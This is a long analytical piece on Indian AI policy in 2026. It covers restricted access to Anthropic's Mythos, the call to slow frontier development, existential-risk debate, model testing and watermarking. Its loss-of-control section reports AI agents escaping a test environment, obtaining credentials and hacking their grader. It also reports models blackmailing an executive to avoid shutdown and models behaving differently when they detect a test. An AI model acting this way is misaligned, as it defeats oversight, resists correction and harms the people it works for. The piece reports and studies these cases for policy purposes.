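Krishnan sounded less definite in August. According to NDTV, he said that some kind of regulation would have to come eventually and that it was probably time "to start thinking about it", although he had announced the start of drafting a month earlier. He may just have been answering casually at a public event. He also insisted that a human must always stay in the loop, which puts more responsibility on the organisations that use AI than on the companies that develop it.

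Krishnan was clearer about dependence. To him, strategic autonomy meant using many suppliers rather than building everything in India. It also meant keeping enough Indian capability at every stage, from components to applications, that other countries would need India too.

The ministry had already begun to act on this idea. At the Confederation of Indian Industry's cybersecurity summit, Krishnan said that India was still exploring participation in Glasswing but "cannot wait for that process", according to Gupta. His remark is a little puzzling if Indian government agencies had received Mythos Preview in June, as Metro Vaartha's sources said. He may have meant Mythos 5, or access for many more organisations.

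In the meantime, the ministry was testing critical code with other models that Krishnan put at "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He did not say how this was measured. Suppose Mythos would find 100 flaws in a payment system and the substitute finds 65. Engineers could repair those 65, which would protect the system from attackers who have only the weaker model, but an attacker with Mythos could still exploit the other 35. Krishnan also urged government departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity, which would help whichever model they used.

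India's own models are a longer-term answer. By late July the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models and approved 9.3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni. That equals about 1,060 chips running for a year, or an average of four or five per project. That much computing could produce some useful small models, but replacing Mythos would take far more.

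According to Gupta, companies were increasingly considering a quicker option, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can run the model on its own machines indefinitely, and no foreign government can switch it off. But it would be strange if restrictions by the United States, which leads Pax Silica, increased reliance on Chinese AI.

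### Harm and loss of access

The two worries can conflict sharply over open-weight models. An Indian bank can keep using such a model whatever Washington decides, but so can a criminal, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. India reportedly sought local hosting of Anthropic's models in May. This would keep data in India, but it would not have helped on 12 June, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

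| Policy | Harm from powerful models | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software faster | Reduces the damage from attacks | No effect |
| Licensing models before sale in India | Could keep a dangerous model off the Indian market | Could delay access, or lead companies to avoid India |
| Assurances from Washington | No effect | Help for as long as Washington keeps them |
| Using several foreign suppliers | Little effect | Softens the loss of any one of them |
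| Running open-weight models in India | Criminals can use the same models | Protects against a cut-off |

Being able to test models is one of the few things that would help with both. In August a column in Business Standard, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), argued that India should build institutions able to judge when a frontier model is safe enough for Indian conditions. The same testers could tell a hospital which substitute to use if its usual model became unavailable. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be well suited to this work if it gets the staff and access it needs.

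The government seems to have turned towards a law more because of harm from AI than because of lost access. Vaishnaw spoke before the American order, so the restrictions came too late to start the change, and the reasons Krishnan gave in July were new threats and the limits of existing rules. Officials responded to the loss of access with diplomacy, in-house testing and Indian models, which makes sense because an Indian Act cannot oblige the American government to let Anthropic sell its models. The restrictions did give Krishnan a good argument for continuing the move towards a law.

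It is harder to say how much of this was due to Mythos. The emergency meeting with the banks took place within about a week of officials telling Aryan about a legal framework, and Krishnan chose a cybersecurity event for his July announcement. But he and Vaishnaw cited deepfakes, labour and an IT Act written in 2000 as reasons India might need a law. The ministry had wanted to replace that Act since at least 2023, and Nadkarni thought the AI provisions might end up in the replacement. Mythos probably brought forward a law that the ministry would have wanted sooner or later.

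## September 2026: the existential risk claim and whether it fits with rapid adoption

Krishnan spoke six days after the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. By then the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had agreed. It was not very daring that week for an official to call existential risk real, but it was more unusual to do so while urging a country of 1.45 billion people to use these companies' technology more.

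### The call to slow down

The September argument began when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also cited a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

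Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack.

He wanted companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. In 2023, he thought the pause others called for made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers.

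Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, with some way of verifying that everyone complies.

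Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes their access as permanent. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and said his company would do something similar with evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay "points towards the right path forward".

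Endorsing the essay committed a company to little, and the evaluators were the only step a company could arrange by itself. Within a week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business faced an American antitrust lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact, Business Standard reported. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. But the Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that it might give China an advantage. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) reports that Pankit Desai, chief executive of the Indian cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubted that development would slow for much the same reason. Two weeks after the essay, China's foreign minister said that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was at least a start on the third step.

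### The response in Delhi

Other Indian officials distanced themselves from this debate. On 17 September Vaishnaw said the government was working with industry to find the right form of regulation. Four days later, Business Standard reported that unnamed ministry officials saw "no reason we should pause any of our research".

The officials had been asked whether India would slow down, and they answered that question. But Amodei had not asked anyone to stop building crop-advice services or translation tools. The officials did not say whether India wanted the American companies to slow down, which was the harder question for India. Krishnan did not address that question either in his statement, as reported.

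### Loss of control

The fear of losing control of AI starts with how developers train it. They reward a model for behaviour that scores well on some measure, which never exactly matches what they want. The model may learn to pursue the score, or something else that happened to go with it during training. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off. So a capable agent with the wrong goal has reasons to acquire resources, resist correction and hide what it is doing. If it is also better at planning and hacking than its supervisors, they may not be able to stop it.

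The incident that alarmed Amodei fits the early part of this story. OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment they were supposed to work in and coordinated through an outside message board. They then gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. One would expect agents that had learned to aim for a high score to try to hack the grader.

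Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He has unusual access to unreleased models, but he gives no calculation for this forecast, and even that much damage would fall well short of extinction.

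*Agentic Misalignment*, a controlled experiment from 2025, isolates the problem better. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

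Sceptics object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers put the compromising email in plain view and left the model few other ways to keep running, so it may simply have continued the story it was given. The objection is serious, but one result counts against it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it thought it was being tested. If it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested.

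This also makes safety tests harder to trust, since a model may behave well because it detects signs of a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. More than 100 experts contributed to their review of the research, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Ravindran, who considers "existential risk" an overused term, is among the contributors.

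The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though these abilities were improving, particularly the ability to work without supervision. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar account. The experts' conclusion is probably the best summary of expert opinion at the start of the year, but they published it on 3 February, before the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer.

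The most confident sceptic is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sums up his position as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". On this view, engineers will correct AI's faults as they find them, just as they do not sell aircraft that they expect to crash. That works if the faults show up while they are still small, as they did at OpenAI. It also requires companies to hold back a product when they find a fault. Amodei wanted an agreement because competition makes this difficult.

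### Misuse for mass harm

AI could also help people who already want to kill. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and most of them have no wish to do so. A model that could guide an amateur through the work would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt it, and only one of them would need to succeed.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. That is a sensible precaution, but failing to rule out that a model would help is much weaker evidence than showing that it would.

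One of the few direct tests supports the sceptics. In mid-2025 Active Site, a biosecurity research group, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A lack of practical laboratory skill seems to have held them back more than a lack of information.

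That result is reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but it is weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models. In hacking, which requires no hands-on lab skill, Mythos had already shown in April that a model could outperform all but the most skilled people.

Misuse of AI is easier to imagine than a machine escaping control, but it is less clearly an existential risk. A released pathogen could kill millions of people, and a cyberattack could leave a country without power for weeks, but humanity would probably recover from either.

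### Concentration of power

An existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Governments have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a small group that controlled it might take power and never have to give it up. A permanent dictatorship would meet the definition because people would have lost most of what the future could have offered them.

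Amodei raised this danger in a January essay, where he described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz summed up the concern as power growing faster than institutions. It also read the essay as a positioning statement, since Amodei runs one of the few companies that might end up with such AI.

No experiments on concentration of power are comparable to the blackmail test. The summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists the international review's three categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. Concentration of power is not a separate category. The main argument for this risk is that a handful of companies in two countries build the strongest models. India experienced some of this directly in June, when a single American order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models everywhere.

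Competition is the best reason for doubt. Several companies have models of similar strength, and Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, so no one is close to a monopoly. But a race between companies also makes loss of control more likely. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down might reduce that risk, but it could also entrench them.

### The companies' motives

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pressed this objection in the week of Krishnan's statement. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to go public, and had boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

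In India, Samrat X and Sharma shared the suspicion but wrote that the heads of the AI companies might be trying to fool everyone and AI might also kill everyone, since "the two are not mutually exclusive". This seems right. A tobacco company's motives for funding research are a reason to check its results, but they don't settle whether smoking causes cancer. The suspicion is a good reason to discount Amodei's six-to-twelve-month forecast somewhat. It is a weaker reason to doubt Coxon, who resigned from his job, or Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

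The outside evaluators are a partial answer, because they would let the public rely on something other than a chief executive's word. It matters a great deal whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

### How likely experts think it is

The largest survey of AI researchers is from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. About 15% of those they contacted took part. Of the participants, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

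The survey's response rate was 15%, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, although the survey covered many other topics. It also predates the agents that caused this year's alarm. The result depends heavily on who is asked. When organisers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

People who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different goals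 will seek the same things, such as resources and survival. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because only people who are already worried study them.

Individual estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99.9%.

| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
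|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent loss of power from AI, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5%, with about 3 points from AI |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within about a century | 1 in 6, with about 10 points from AI |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within a decade | More than 10% |
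| Yann LeCun | Catastrophe from AI | Below 0.01% |
| Balaraman Ravindran, February 2026 | Existential risk, mentioned in passing | 0.0001% |

These people were not all estimating the same thing, and none of the numbers comes from counting past cases. Still, the researchers' median of 5% is 50,000 times the figure Ravindran used to argue that clinics should come before remote dangers. Even a reader who puts little trust in the 5% could think his figure needed more support.

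In November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating the risk as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build and govern AI. This correction is useful because, if the chance is 5% with careless developers and 1% with careful ones, a government can act to lower the risk without first settling which number is right.

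The word "real" in Business Today's headline is defensible, because the evidence shows that models sometimes work against their developers' intentions and many well-informed people think this could lead to catastrophe. But the evidence doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, and nobody has demonstrated that the later steps toward it would happen.

### The case for adopting AI anyway

Krishnan's two claims fit together if using AI adds little to the danger. On this argument, the risk comes from training ever more capable models, and India does not train frontier models. If India refused to use them, American and Chinese companies would still build them, and Indians would face the same chance of catastrophe without the better clinics and more productive offices.

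Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) makes most of this argument. India does train models, and 12 of the 20 proposals the government has identified are for large language models. One of these, from the Bengaluru company Sarvam, has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But these projects are mainly meant for Indian needs such as speech and health care, and a pause would delay abilities the country is only beginning to acquire.

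A boycott might achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that India provides 3% of a developer's revenue, and that the developer needs a year's revenue to pay for its next model. Losing its Indian customers would delay the model by about 11 days, while India would forgo all the benefits of AI. The delay would still be short if India's true share were twice as large.

The risk also differs between existing models and future ones. Using an existing chatbot to summarise medical records adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction, but building a far more capable system could add much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a chance of catastrophe a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. It concludes that even a low probability would justify heavy spending on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing such AI at all. A government could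 reasonably be enthusiastic about existing models and still want to delay far more capable ones.

On 24 September the head of the Indian industry association Nasscom said that Indian companies would have 5 to 10 years of work putting AI into use even if innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). He was talking about adoption, but if he is right, a slowdown at the frontier would do India very little harm for years, because its companies have hardly begun to use what already exists. People who put adoption first would therefore have less reason than they might think to oppose a slowdown, and Indian officials could have supported Amodei's call without giving up anything they wanted.

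### Demand for frontier models

A familiar weakness of the calculation about the 11 days is that almost any customer could make it. A country of ten million people could say, almost correctly, that its carbon emissions make no difference to the climate, but if every country reasoned like that, the emissions would continue. Likewise, customers together pay for frontier AI, even if none of them pays for much of it.

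India's own share still seems small. Basu (2026) reports in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that only 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States. Private investment in Indian AI more than tripled in 2025 but came to just $4.1 billion. On these figures, Krishnan's adoption drive has barely started, and current Indian demand can't be financing much of the race.

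Investors pay for today's training runs because they expect enormous sales later. When a company talks about a $30 trillion market, it presumably includes places like India, where most firms are not yet customers. Indians already use Anthropic's models a great deal, though they may not spend much on them.

How much India's adoption of AI supports the race depends on which models it uses. A bank that subscribes to the strongest model every year supports the race directly, while a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers sends little or no money to a frontier developer. Das reports that many businesses were being advised to use cheaper and less capable models for the time being. Krishnan and the finance ministry's economists had already favoured small models for reasons of cost and independence. Adopting small models is also easiest to reconcile with a belief in existential risk,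 although nobody in the government seems to have made that argument.

### AI agents in Indian systems

Adoption also affects how much harm a bad model could do. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but an agent that pays invoices or adjusts a power grid needs passwords and permissions that it can misuse.

Suppose 20 state electricity companies give the same foreign model control over repairs and switching. Each company tests it and finds nothing wrong. If the model has a fault that appears only in rare conditions, or a hacker finds wording that makes it follow his instructions, all 20 companies are exposed at once. If each company had its own human control room instead, a mistake in one would probably not spread to the others.

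Rapid adoption affects how much a dangerous model could reach, but not the chance that a developer somewhere builds one. In Amodei's botnet scenario, a badly defended server in Lucknow is as useful to the agents as one in Ohio. Down To Earth's *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026) reports researchers' view that safety work must catch up before companies deploy frontier AI on a large scale. That view conflicts with rapid adoption more directly than anything in the slowdown call.

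The conflict is manageable for many uses. A translation service that cannot send money or change records can spread quickly without much danger of this kind. For riskier uses, the government could extend the Reserve Bank's advice on banks' agents to power, water and hospitals. That would slow some projects and might irritate a minister who wanted results within 12 to 18 months.

### Whether India can be a bystander

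In the argument for adopting AI anyway, India is affected by frontier development but does not shape it. Ajay Kumar disputed this in *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), a column for the eve of Gandhi's birthday. *Ahimsa* means non-violence, and Kumar wrote that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity. He thought the world faced two dangers, superintelligence and its concentration in two countries. He argued that India "cannot be a bystander" because everyone would live with the consequences.

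Kumar accepted that India's approach had been pragmatic and that development and productivity were its more immediate needs. But he wanted regulations that become stricter as a system becomes more capable, much as laboratories must take more precautions with more dangerous pathogens. He argued that the European Union's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to how people use them, and that a customer-service agent might gradually become able to do far more than answer customers. He also wanted officials to have delegated powers to act quickly when new risks appear, and India to bring together countries outside the American and Chinese camps.

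Thresholds of this kind would be the first Indian measure aimed at the danger Krishnan called real. They would be difficult to apply because someone has to measure capability, and models can behave differently when tested. Kumar recognised that the IndiaAI Mission would have to invest in evaluation. *The door is open* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion piece published within minutes of the report on Krishnan's remarks, likewise urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

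Both proposals depend on India's weight as a market, which conflicts with defending adoption on the grounds that Indian customers are too few to keep the race going. If they are that few, a threat to exclude a developer from India would have little effect. If they are important enough for the threat to work, their money also helps pay for frontier development.

India may still have some influence now, because developers may value what it will spend in ten years. How much influence it needs depends on what it asks for. A company might well give Indian testers a few weeks with a new model before release, since that would be a small concession, but it would be very unlikely to stop training one at the Indian government's request.

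### Binding tests

The Indian debate over tests centred on who should have to take them. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needs "an independent regulator with actual teeth". He said it should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He would leave low-risk applications to voluntary standards. His company would presumably gain from compulsory testing, but his reasons are sound regardless. An industry body cannot hold its own members to account, and a model tested in California may fail on Indian accents or discriminate by caste.

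Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thought a blanket law would burden startups that only build on other people's models. He wanted rules to stay voluntary for model developers but be binding on organisations that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would support stricter rules if an Indian laboratory began training models at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm.

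Mangalwedhe's approach looks better for discrimination in lending, because a regulator can find the bank and order it to compensate people. But it leaves a gap for catastrophic risks. India may not train a frontier model for many years, and a rule that applies only after systemic harm comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Padmanabhuni's regulator would cover that case in principle, but only for models whose developers want to sell in India.

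The two men agreed that India needs to be able to test AI systems independently, and Mangalwedhe thought this mattered more than another set of principles. India's ability to do so may depend on the US government. In late September, Business Standard reported that Donald Trump had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a British agency. Britain is a US ally with more experience of testing frontier models than almost anyone, so India might not get access even if the companies were willing to cooperate.

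India has more control over its own buyers. The government could bar banks, hospitals and electricity companies from giving an agent access to important systems until Indian testers had examined it. A developer could still refuse to cooperate, or be forbidden to by its own government, but the developer would then lose those contracts and its untested agent would be kept out of the power grid.

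## October to December 2026: the promised consultation paper and its delay

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. A consultation paper sets out proposals for public comment, so this one would have shown whether the government wanted binding tests or any other duty on frontier developers. It had not appeared by 6 December.

### The announcement

Vaishnaw was speaking at the Indian launch of the World Bank's World Development Report, which this year is about AI. He said the time had come for a regulatory framework and that he would ask his department to "come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) has the fullest account. His statement was slightly odd, since Krishnan had announced three months earlier that drafting would begin. It suggests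 that little of the paper existed yet, in which case a month was always optimistic.

He said the most important subject was safety "related to AI use". He also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skilling, and making sure that no section of society is left behind. Psychological disorders are new to the government's list, and presumably refer to people who become dependent or deluded through using chatbots. Officials had been raising all the other subjects in speeches for a year or more.

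The word "use" probably matters more than "safety". A hospital can use a model safely or carelessly, but the fear of losing control of AI is mainly about how developers train models and what those models can do. At the same event, Vaishnaw said the government was seeking a five-year supply of computing power, starting with a tender for 5,000 of the estimated 10,000 specialised chips needed. He promoted AI and promised to regulate it in the same speech, which is consistent with Krishnan's position in September.

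On 23 October he told the NDTV World Summit that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). As recently as 19 December 2025, the government had told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single law covering all sectors at that stage. The deadline for the consultation paper was already slipping, as he now said only that it would come "in the coming weeks". The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) gave the same timing.

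According to EconoTimes, he did not explain why the government had changed its mind. Andhrajyothy's Telugu article *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026) linked the planned law to worldwide concern about models that break their restrictions and act secretly. That would bring the law much closer to existential risk, but the newspaper seems to have made the connection itself.

Vaishnaw's most relevant proposal that day was for the countries with the three or four strongest AI industries, among which he presumably counts India, to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. This resembles the common standards Amodei asked for in September. But it is a diplomatic proposal, and Vaishnaw did not say that the paper would include it.

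### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that law alone could not regulate AI, so "we have to bring a techno-legal solution". He meant that the government would enforce its rules partly through technical tools. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework.

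Watermarking is a good example. When someone generates an image, the AI tool makes changes to the pixels that are too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the key can find the pattern and tell that the image came from that tool. The legal half of the solution would require toolmakers to add the mark, and platforms to check for it and label what they find.

In the case of the retired teacher in Nagpur, the social network could label the video of the fake banker as AI-generated as soon as the fraudster uploaded it. That would improve on the February rules, under which the three-hour limit starts only when a court or competent authority flags the content, according to The New Indian Express.

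The mark works only if the fraudster cooperates or is too lazy to remove it. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he can delete the part of the program that adds the mark. If he uses a commercial tool, he may be able to damage the mark by cropping or compressing the video, filming it off a screen, or passing it through a second model. Some marking methods survive some of this treatment, but none survives all of it. Viewers who have learned to expect a label on fakes may then trust an unmarked fake more.

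A watermark also shows how someone made a video, not whether it is honest. A minister's speech that AI has dubbed into Tamil would carry the same mark as the video of the fake banker. And if a forger learned to copy the pattern, he could add it to a real recording, which a politician could then dismiss as AI.

Detectors that look for signs of fakery rather than relying on a watermark avoid some of these problems. The government funds research on deepfake detection under the IndiaAI Mission, IANS reported. But even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large social network. Suppose people upload a million videos a day, 1,000 of them deepfakes, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine videos. It would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A platform could use it to choose which videos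 a person should review, but not to delete videos automatically.

Technical tools could also help control more dangerous systems. A rule might require AI agents to keep tamper-proof logs, or require a power company to install a switch that cuts an agent off. Vaishnaw's example was deepfakes, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that he had these other uses in mind.

### The missed deadline

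The month ended on 8 November. The next day Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. The government could make such a request without a consultation paper, and it would keep some untested foreign models away from weapons. But it would not make the Indian replacements safe, and they would need testing too.

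Hindustan Times reported the delay on 6 December, saying that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. Its summary line placed the delay "amid global concerns over AI and encryption", which establishes only that the delay and the concerns coincided. The ministry most likely meant the encryption news, which was widely reported that week, but this is an inference. Neither the headline nor the summary gives a new date, and none has turned up elsewhere.

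The alarm over encryption became public about three weeks after the original deadline, so it cannot easily explain why the ministry missed that deadline. The ministry may have been warned privately beforehand, may have had other advances in mind, or may simply have been late. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. Eight months after that date, the second was still not ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). That committee works under the commerce ministry, so its record is only weak evidence about MeitY, but it shows that Indian papers on AI can run late for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

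### The encryption scare

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Banks, hospitals and messaging services depend on nobody finding a shortcut. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) reported that AI's recent success in high-level mathematics had made people wonder whether it might find one.

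On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It said frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is stronger than the agency's statement, since a discovery can weaken a system without breaking it.

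Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind encryption. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the companies said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" but that they would finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The move is better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than the reassurance, because it costs them money.

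A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had also announced that its models had found a theoretical method that might one day weaken some of the planned replacements. The two companies said this was unrelated to the weaknesses they confirmed on 5 December. Even so, a government that ordered every bank to adopt one particular replacement might later have to order a second change.

For India, the practical danger is to payments and bank records. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so banks can't wait for someone to demonstrate an attack. The Reserve Bank has set up a committee, Q-SAFE, to examine stronger protection for financial transactions and sensitive data, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026). Together with the Reserve Bank's existing powers over banks, that committee is a more useful response than any MeitY consultation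 paper could be.

The scare might justify rewriting the chapter on cybersecurity, but the ministry could still have published the chapters on deepfakes and added a question about cryptography, since a consultation paper is supposed to ask questions. Frontier models will keep developing, and if a surprising result every few months is enough to delay the paper, there will never be a good time to publish it.

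The episode suggests that the paper ought to cover models before they go on sale, because the ones that found these weaknesses were not on sale to anyone. Their developers told the US government, and most of the world learned from the news. An Indian law that applied only when a company began selling a model in India would not have covered those models.

### What a law on existential risk would need

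A law aimed at existential risk would have to cover the companies that train frontier models, including those outside India. It would also need to require them to test models before release and report near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment.

The European Union's AI Act now sets some requirements on all four points. The United States has no general federal AI law, but California has had a law on frontier AI since January 2026.

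| | Vaishnaw's remarks in October | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | Industry should take "primary responsibility" | Must assess and reduce systemic risks | California: large developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks |
| Testing before release | Shared principles for evaluation, by agreement between countries | Developers must test their models, but need no permission to release them | Federal testing is voluntary; California requires a summary of risk assessments at release |
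| Incident reporting | No new duty reported | Serious incidents must go to the EU's AI Office | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Foreign companies | Nothing reported | Covers any company that puts a model on the EU market | Most frontier developers are American |

Neither set of rules would stop a determined company from training a dangerous model. The EU relies on developers to do much of the testing themselves, although it can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI. But California's rules cover unreleased models to a small extent, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

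Vaishnaw's list falls well short of this. "Safety" in the finished paper may include frontier models, since Vaishnaw left the word undefined and Krishnan had cited American restrictions on such models in July. But judging by the reported remarks, the paper is mainly about harms that Indian users already suffer, and the September claim about existential risk has no obvious place in it.

Companies that sell frontier models in Europe already have to document their tests and risks. An Indian law could usefully require them to give the same documents to the IndiaAI Safety Institute and to report serious incidents to India as well as to Brussels. This would add little work, so companies would find it hard to argue that sharing them stifles innovation. The institute would still need staff who can read the documents critically.

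Applying Indian law to foreign companies is also less new than it may sound. India's data protection Act of 2023 already covers companies abroad that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India, although enforcing a law abroad is harder than extending its scope.

Government purchasing might help here. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that departments would buy AI through empanelment, under which the government approves a list of companies and only those may bid for its contracts. He did not present this as a safety measure, but the government could make independent testing and incident reporting conditions of joining the list without waiting for Parliament.

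### Industry's response

Few companies have said much publicly about the paper, understandably, as there is no text to respond to. Five days after the announcement, Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, praised India's "very smart approach" of regulating without stifling innovation or investment (IANS, *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment*, 2026). He expected this balance to continue for a while as the technology developed.

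Patel was praising the existing approach and could not have been endorsing proposals that nobody had published. He also has a commercial interest, because a law that made companies document their models would probably bring IBM more customers. In the same interview he said that the Indian IT company Infosys had abandoned its own system for governing AI and adopted IBM's.

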